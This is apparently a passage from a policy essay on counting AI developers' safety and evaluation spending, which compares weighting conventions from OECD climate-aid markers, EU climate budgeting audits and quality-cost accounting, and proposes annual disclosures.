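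These distinctions carry over to AI fairly well. A virology evaluation that a company commissioned only because of its safety framework would be "principal". A coding benchmark that the product team wanted anyway, but that the safety team improved, would be "significant". If the invented developer treated all its red-teaming as principal and all its evaluations as significant, and counted significant work at half its cost, its safety spending would be $560 million, or 5.6%. If it counted everything at half cost, the share would be 4.6%.

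The OECD describes its climate markers as "descriptive rather than quantitative". They show how widely donors consider climate in their projects, and each marker applies to a project's full value. But governments have to report an amount of climate finance to the United Nations, so most convert the scores into amounts by choosing a weight to apply to each project's value.

OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024) shows how little donors agree on weights. Of the 30 donors that responded, 20 mainly used fixed weights. All of these counted principal projects in full except Switzerland, which counted 85%, but the weights for significant projects ranged from 30% to 100%. Applying these weights to all $320 million of the invented developer's evaluation and red-teaming would give totals from $96 million to $320 million.

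| Weight | Some donors that use it for "significant" climate aid | Invented developer's safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Canada | 4.0% |
| 40% | European Union, Norway, Sweden | 4.3% |
| 50% | Germany, Japan, Spain | 4.6% |
| 100% | Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia | 6.2% |

Canada counts 30% of its mixed projects as climate work and Poland counts 100%, but these are unlikely to be the true shares. The weights are conventions, as a half weight for AI testing would be. A convention can still be useful if everyone follows the same one and nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

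Some donors make a more careful estimate. The United Kingdom assesses the parts of each programme separately, and Finland's weights for significant projects range from 1% to 50%. AI Futures Project suggests a similar approach for AI as an alternative to compulsory publication. Auditors would estimate how much a company could gain from the capability insights in its safety research, and the regulator would adjust the required minimum accordingly. This would be more accurate than a flat 50% if the auditors estimated well, but they would be predicting the commercial value of research that may not have reached a product yet.

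An institution that has a target and also controls the weights can overcount its progress. The EU promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action and measured this spending with weights of 0%, 40% and 100%, adapted from the Rio markers. In 2021, the European Commission announced that the EU had spent €216 billion, or 20.1%. The European Court of Auditors concluded that this was at least €72 billion too high and that the real share was around 13%.

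Much of the overstatement came from generous weights for farm spending, but the auditors found other problems that an AI developer could easily reproduce. Rail projects counted at 100% under one fund and 40% under another. The Commission applied newer, higher weights to old transport and energy projects, which raised one programme's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. It generally counted planned or committed money, some of which might never be spent. For one fund, it included €1.5 billion that national governments had paid.

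An AI company could raise its total for safety work by giving evaluations a higher weight this year than last, by counting a large testing budget that it hadn't finished spending, or by claiming credit for tests of its models that donors or taxpayers had funded.

Bundling projects would be an even simpler way to inflate the total. Suppose a company has a $10 million safety evaluation and a $90 million product-testing project. It can count $10 million if it reports them separately, but $50 million if it merges them into one "mixed" project at half weight. A rule against bundling would help, but large AI projects often combine several aims for good reasons.

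The EU method also ignored the possibility that spending could make climate change worse. France's budget reports do count harmful spending, and the European Court of Auditors notes that France classed 6.6% of its spending as favourable to the environment and 1.7% as unfavourable. A similar report on AI could identify tests that had probably advanced dangerous capabilities more than safety, although few companies would volunteer their own projects.

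The comparison with aid has two weaknesses: an AI company's project documents are usually private, and it is easy to add a sentence about safety to them. Donors score an aid project by its stated purpose, which they record before the work begins, and the OECD checks whether project descriptions support the scores. In one of the OECD's examples, a project to help a health service treat waterborne diseases can have a climate marker if its documents say that climate change is making those diseases more common, but not if they never mention climate.

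The aid rules have another, more fundamental weakness. The OECD says a project probably shouldn't count if its only environmental aim is to limit the damage it causes itself, or if it merely follows local environmental law. That makes sense for a road or a power station, but most of a developer's safety work aims to limit harm from its own models, and the law now requires some of it. Applied literally, the aid rules would score nearly all of this work zero, including much of the $300 million that counts under every rule in the example.

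### Reporting measurement separately

If a developer reports 3.0% for safety research and 3.2% for measurement, readers can decide for themselves whether testing counts as safety work. They can add the two figures to get 6.2%, use only the first, or give measurement some other weight.

Separate figures also let readers judge changes that a single total would hide. Suppose the invented developer doubled its testing to $640 million and cut other safety research from $300 million to $200 million, with the same overall budget. If it counted both as safety work, the safety share of its budget would rise from 6.2% to 8.4%. Separate figures would show testing rising from 3.2% to 6.4% and other safety research falling from 3.0% to 2.0%.

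Environmental accounts already work this way. Under air protection, INE's *Classification of Environmental Protection Activities and Expenditure (CEPA 2000)*, the Spanish statistics office's copy of the older international scheme, lists measurement separately from preventing pollution and treating exhaust gases. Eurostat's newer version keeps the separate lines. A government can therefore include measurement in its total for environmental protection while showing how much money went to measurement and how much to cleanup.

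Eurostat also puts research and development in a separate division. The same rule in AI would separate inventing a better way to detect sandbagging from running an established test on the latest model. The one-third target clearly covers inventing the method but may not cover running the routine test.

Manufacturers have another version, which divides quality costs into prevention, appraisal and failure. ASQ, the American Society for Quality, credits Armand Feigenbaum, a former head of quality control at General Electric, with the first text to make this division, and Quality Magazine dates the idea to an article he published in 1956. Prevention includes training workers and planning production well. Appraisal means measuring and monitoring, and Austenfeld's *The Cost of Quality* describes it as the inspections a company needs because its quality isn't perfect.

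ASQ's *Cost of Quality (COQ)* divides failure costs according to when somebody finds the defect. Internal failure costs come from scrapping or repairing a product before delivery, and external failure costs come from handling complaints, returns and warranty claims afterwards.

This scheme separates finding a problem from fixing it, a distinction that gets confusing in AI red-teaming. Paying someone to search for a jailbreak would be an appraisal cost. Retraining the model to resist it before launch would be an internal failure cost, and rushing out a fix after customers had found it would be an external failure cost. Removing dangerous biology papers from the training data would be a prevention cost.

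However, ASQ describes quality accounting as a way for a company to find savings, so a factory that needs fewer inspections and repairs is usually doing well. A safety spending target treats higher spending as better, so a developer that released a badly flawed model and spent heavily on repairing it could look more responsible than one that had built a safer model to begin with.

Manufacturers also pay for many of their own failures through scrap, refunds and repairs, but the worst harm from an AI model would fall mostly on other people and might never enter the developer's accounts. So a low external failure cost could mean either that the model was safe or that the developer hadn't paid for the damage.

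Good categories don't guarantee good figures either. In a 2025 survey that ASQ cites, only 31% of respondents felt they fully understood how quality costs affected their organisation's finances. Companies that don't track these costs give reasons such as lack of management support, the time and expense, and missing cost data. AI developers would probably run into the same problems, at least in the first few years.

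Separate reporting leaves open whether a company has met a target, which is its main failure. A regulator with a 5% minimum would still have to decide whether the invented developer's 3.2% for measurement counted towards it. Until then, the company could advertise the combined 6.2% and critics could quote the remaining 3.0%.

The company could also move work between the lines. Calling its in-house evaluations "safety research" would raise that line to 4.2% and lower measurement to 2.0%. It would gain less from this than under most other rules, because the sum would stay at 6.2% and a reader comparing two years could see that one line had grown as the other shrank. Automated red-teaming is harder to divide. OpenAI's GPT-Red found attacks and trained models to resist them in the same process, so any split of its computing cost between measuring and fixing would be partly arbitrary, and a third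 line for joint work would be more honest.

### What an outsider would need to know

An outsider could apply any of the five rules if developers disclosed a few things each year:

1. The total research budget, and whether it includes the computing used to serve customers.
2. Separate amounts for evaluations, red-teaming and other safety research, with definitions and a few examples of borderline work.
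3. How much of each amount went to outside organisations, and what free computing or model access the developer gave them.
4. How much of the evaluation and red-teaming led to a safeguard, with a list that connects each test to the change and the retest.
5. How much of the work also served product development, including whether training teams reused the tasks, graders or transcripts.

With the budget and the separate amounts, an outsider can count all the work, count none of it, apply any single weight or report measurement separately. Information about outside organisations helps them avoid the mistake that turns 6.2% into 4.8%, and avoid counting a contract twice when adding up several companies' spending. They need to know the link to safeguards only if they use the rule that depends on it. With information about reuse, they could choose a weight based on that information instead of using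 50% because it is a round number.

The first table in this section needed only eight amounts: the research budget, four types of spending and, for three of those types, the part that led to a safeguard. A competitor would learn very little about how to build a model from totals like these. The list of safeguards is more sensitive because attackers could learn from it where a model had been weak. A developer could give the full list to an auditor and publish a shorter one. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* suggests a similar minimum for evaluations, in which companies disclose whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold they set in advance.

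The amounts should cover money the company actually spent. If the company changes a definition, it should recalculate the previous year's figures using the new one. Otherwise, relabeled spending could look like a new commitment.

A company could fill in all eight amounts and still describe product tests as evaluations, so an auditor would also need to look at a sample of projects and talk to the people who did the work. The European Court of Auditors needed more than the 20.1% figure to reassess the climate total. It used the Commission's own three weights and checked whether each main programme deserved the weight it had received.
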